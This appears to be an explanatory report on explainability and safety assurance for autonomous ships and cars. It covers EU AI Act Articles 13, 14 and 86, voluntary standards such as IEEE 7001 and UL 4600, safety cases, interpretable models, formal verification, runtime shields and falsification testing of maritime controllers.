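The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law and contains the best-known legal provisions on explanation. Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand a system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Neither article sets a minimum score for explanations.

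Most of this does not apply directly to cars or ship equipment. Section B of Annex I lists older EU product laws, including the rules for approving motor vehicles and the directive on marine equipment. If an AI system is high-risk because of its role in a product covered by these laws, only a few articles of the Act apply under Article 2(2), not including Articles 13 and 14. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under those older laws. The requirements in Articles 13 and 14 could therefore eventually apply to cars through vehicle regulations.

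Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision about them that has legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. The right wasn't written for decisions like a robotaxi's swerve, and the Act excludes safety components for managing road traffic from it. An injured passenger would probably have to use liability law or the accident investigation to find out what happened.

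The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package known as the Omnibus, so readers should check the amended text to see which duties apply on a given date.

### Voluntary standards

The IEEE 7001-2021 standard comes closest to a measurable requirement. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, the public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, level 1 requires documentation and level 2 requires interactive training material. At level 3 the system must explain its most recent action on request, at level 4 it must also answer questions about what it would do in other situations, and at level 5 it must continuously provide explanations adapted to the user.

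An assessor can check that a ship has a button that produces an explanation, but that doesn't show the explanation is true. A driving model that writes a reason for every action could plausibly meet level 3 (explanations on request) even if its reasons often fail to match its path, as Alpamayo-1.5's do. A higher level also isn't always better for the user. An officer with two minutes to avoid a collision may be better off with explanations on request than with a continuous commentary.

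Three other standards are less specific about explanations. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a general guide to explainability for machine learning, sets out what different groups might want from an explanation and which methods could provide it. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and calls for an organised argument that the AI is safe enough. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a full safety case and lists many topics and pitfalls that the case must address, but leaves developers to justify their own measures of acceptable risk.

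| Text | Status in October 2026 | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| MASS Code | Voluntary, in effect since 1 July | Operating limits, data logs, override; "explainable" has no test |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Adopted by the forum in June; objection period still running for the UN Regulation | Whether the safety case holds |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Law, but not directly applicable to most vehicle and marine equipment | Whether users can interpret and override the system, with no set score |
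| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary | Whether a given kind of explanation exists |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Voluntary | Whether developers considered suitable methods |
| ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | Voluntary | Whether the safety argument and its evidence hold |

None of the standards in the table seems to set a minimum for an explanation's fidelity or for how much it improves an operator's decisions. A developer could therefore comply with several of them while providing explanations that are false or useless.

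### Where an explanation fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes its parts as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The main claim for a docking controller might be that it can dock a certain ship at a certain quay in winds of up to ten metres per second. The developer would divide this into smaller claims and support each with evidence.

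| Claim | Main evidence | Possible use of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The controller keeps clear of obstacles within its limits | Simulated and real dockings | Suggests conditions that still need testing |
| The system detects when it is outside its limits | Tests with strong wind and failed sensors | Tells the officer which limit it has passed |
| The officer takes over in time | Simulator trials with planted faults | Helps the officer recognise a fault |
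| Investigators can find the cause of an accident | Logs that reproduce the controller's commands | Narrows down possible causes |

In the first row, an explanation helps developers decide what to test, but the tests provide the evidence for the safety claim. An assessor shouldn't accept a plausible attribution plot as evidence that the ship keeps clear of moored boats. In the third row, the explanation is part of the safety equipment, because the claim depends on how well the officer performs with the explanation.

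Suppose the controller begins a dangerous manoeuvre in one docking in 1,000, and the developer claims that officers catch 90% of them. If $p$ is the rate of dangerous manoeuvres and $c$ the share that officers catch, the remaining rate is

$$p(1-c)=0.001\times(1-0.9)=0.0001,$$

or one in 10,000. If officers really catch only 60%, the rate is four in 10,000, four times what the developer claimed. A fidelity score can't show which figure is right. The developer would have to measure $c$ with officers, using the explanations they will have on the bridge and at the rate of failures they are likely to meet. If most of the planted faults are obvious, or if they occur every few minutes, the trial will probably make $c$ look too high.

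### Is an explanation necessary for safety?

In principle, a vehicle can be safe even if nobody can explain its decisions. For example, a ferry in sheltered water might have a learned controller that no one understands, but be safe because of thorough tests, an independent emergency stop and a speed limit low enough that hitting the quay would do no damage.

An explanation is not necessary for safety, and even an accurate one may not be sufficient. If a ship is heading for a moored boat because its reward favours a quick arrival, a display that accurately reports this does not change the ship's course. To prevent a collision, someone must still understand the message, have time to respond and have a working override.

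This argument is correct but incomplete, because it treats safety as a property of the vehicle alone. Many safety cases will include a claim that a person catches the controller's mistakes. That person needs some information about what the controller is doing, although a predicted path or a warning may help more than a reason for its actions. The argument is also weaker for a large ship in a gale than for the slow ferry, because few tests may cover those conditions and an emergency stop could leave the ship drifting. A developer who relies less on human intervention can reasonably do without explanations for operators, but needs correspondingly stronger evidence about the controller.

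### Controllers that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining opaque models when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation of such a model can't be completely faithful. If it were, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a reader can't tell which cases those are.

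Rudin also disputes the assumption that a readable model must be less accurate. In one of her examples, a few rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will offend again. She suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable one performs equally well, or at least requiring developers to report how well the readable alternatives perform.

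That example involves a single prediction based on a few meaningful facts, which is very different from driving. Rudin's case looks stronger for the Trondheim controller, whose inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, than for a car that steers from camera images. Even for that controller, the trees that imitated the network docked less well than the network did. But the researchers were mainly trying to explain the network, so their results don't rule out a readable controller that could match it. The planner that Jose and colleagues used for collision avoidance, with its seven written costs, is another way to get decisions that people can trace.

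Readability doesn't make a controller safe either, since engineers can misread a rule or fail to notice that one is missing. Still, Rudin's milder proposal would suit ships well. An assessor could ask the developer of a learned docking controller to report how a good planner and a small decision tree performed in the same tests. If the network's only advantage were docking ten seconds faster, it would be hard to justify using a controller that is more difficult to check.

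### Proofs and shields

Other approaches leave the network unexplained and check what it does. *Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that a system always meets a stated requirement. Suppose one unit of a network computes a thrust command

$$u=\max(0,\;3d-2v)$$

where the distance $d$ lies between 1 and 2 and the speed $v$ between 0 and 1, in suitable units. The first term then lies between 3 and 6 and the second subtracts between 0 and 2, so $u$ must lie between 1 and 6. If the limit for the thruster is 7, the command is safe for every state in the range, including states that nobody has tested.

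The ranges become less exact as a calculation passes through more units. If two units both output $d$ and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. But a program that keeps only the ranges would calculate a range from −1 to 1. In a large network, such errors can accumulate until the program can't prove anything useful, and more exact methods take much longer. Proving that a ship avoids a collision is even harder because it requires modeling the ship and the other vessels over hundreds of decisions.

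A *runtime shield* is a program that checks each command just before the vehicle carries it out and replaces it if it breaks a rule. The hand-written braking rule in the Nashville cruise controller is a simple example. For a ship approaching a quay at speed $v$ that can slow by at most $b$ metres per second every second, the stopping distance is

$$D=\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 2 metres per second with $b=0.05$, the ship needs 40 metres to stop. A shield could therefore leave the learned controller's actions unchanged until the quay is just over 40 metres ahead, and then brake.

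When the shield acts, it can also display a true explanation, such as "braking because the ship needs 40 metres to stop". The explanation is true because the condition it states is the one that triggered the brake. It doesn't cover why the learned controller was approaching too fast, which the developer would still need to find out.

The shield depends on an accurate value for $b$. If a following wind halves the ship's deceleration, the stopping distance doubles to 80 metres, and the shield starts braking 40 metres too late. A larger safety margin would avoid this, but it would interrupt many safe dockings in calm weather.

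### Searching for a failure

*Falsification* is a search for situations in which a controller breaks a rule. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, used it to train an RL controller to follow the COLREGs in simulation. They first wrote the rules in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must happen and when. Lightly simplified, the rule for a ship that has to give way is

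$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{encounter}\Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{t_m}(\text{turn})\wedge\mathbf{F}_{2t_m}(\text{clear})\big)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\mathbf{F}_{t}$ means "at some moment within time $t$". If another vessel stays on a collision course long enough, the ship must make the required turn within time $t_m$ and be clear of the danger within twice that time.

The search depends on a measure of how close the controller comes to breaking the rule. Suppose the rule requires a turn of at least 20 degrees. If the controller turns 31 degrees in one encounter, its margin is 11 degrees. If it turns 22 degrees in a second, the margin is 2, and if it turns 15 degrees in a third, the margin is −5 and it has broken the rule. Pass or fail scoring would treat the first two encounters alike, but the margins show that the second is nearer to a failure, so the search can try similar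 encounters next.

A ship can also satisfy the rule because it never meets another vessel. Müller and colleagues therefore measure separately how close the vessels are to an encounter and how well the controller responds to it. The search first brings the other vessel into an encounter, then looks for movements that make the response worse. The other vessel must obey its own rules throughout, since otherwise it could cause a failure by ramming the ship.

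When the search finds a failure, that encounter can enter the pool of training scenarios, where newer scenarios replace the oldest. The controller then trains with PPO on encounters drawn from the pool. Müller and colleagues report that, in simulations of two vessels on the open sea, this produced more relevant training scenarios and more consistent compliance with the rules.

For a developer, a failure found this way has clear advantages over a saliency map or a set of scores. It is a specific encounter that anyone can replay and that the developer can run again after retraining, and the violated rule shows what went wrong. But it doesn't reveal what in the network caused the failure. If the search finds nothing, the controller may still fail in an encounter the search didn't reach, so falsification gives weaker assurance than a proof.

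### Rules that nobody wrote down

All these checks are limited to what someone thought to specify. Müller and colleagues tested three rules, for crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters in which the controller's ship must give way. Their rules don't cover its duties when the other vessel should give way. Their experiments don't include a third vessel, so a controller could pass every test and still turn away from one ship into the path of another. The equations for the ship's motion also leave out wind and current.

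Some rules are also hard to write precisely. The COLREGs refer to good seamanship, and they allow a ship to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. In one of the trials by Jose and colleagues, most of the officers preferred a manoeuvre that broke a rule. A shield that enforced the written rule would have blocked that manoeuvre, whether or not the officers were right.

Explanations can help here because they sometimes reveal a problem that nobody was looking for. Suppose an attribution method suggests that a docking controller slows for patches of bright water. No one would have thought to write a rule about that, but once an engineer suspects it, they can test it in hundreds of simulated scenes. If the suspicion is right, the developer can add those scenes to the training and a matching requirement to the safety case. If it's wrong, the tests will show that too, and the developer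 will have used some computing time on a mistaken explanation.

This demands less of an explanation than convincing an officer to leave the controller alone. But it works only if someone examines the explanations closely enough to become suspicious. When Anderson and colleagues showed reward bars to about 60 people, only eight noticed that the controller was predicting penalties that made no sense.
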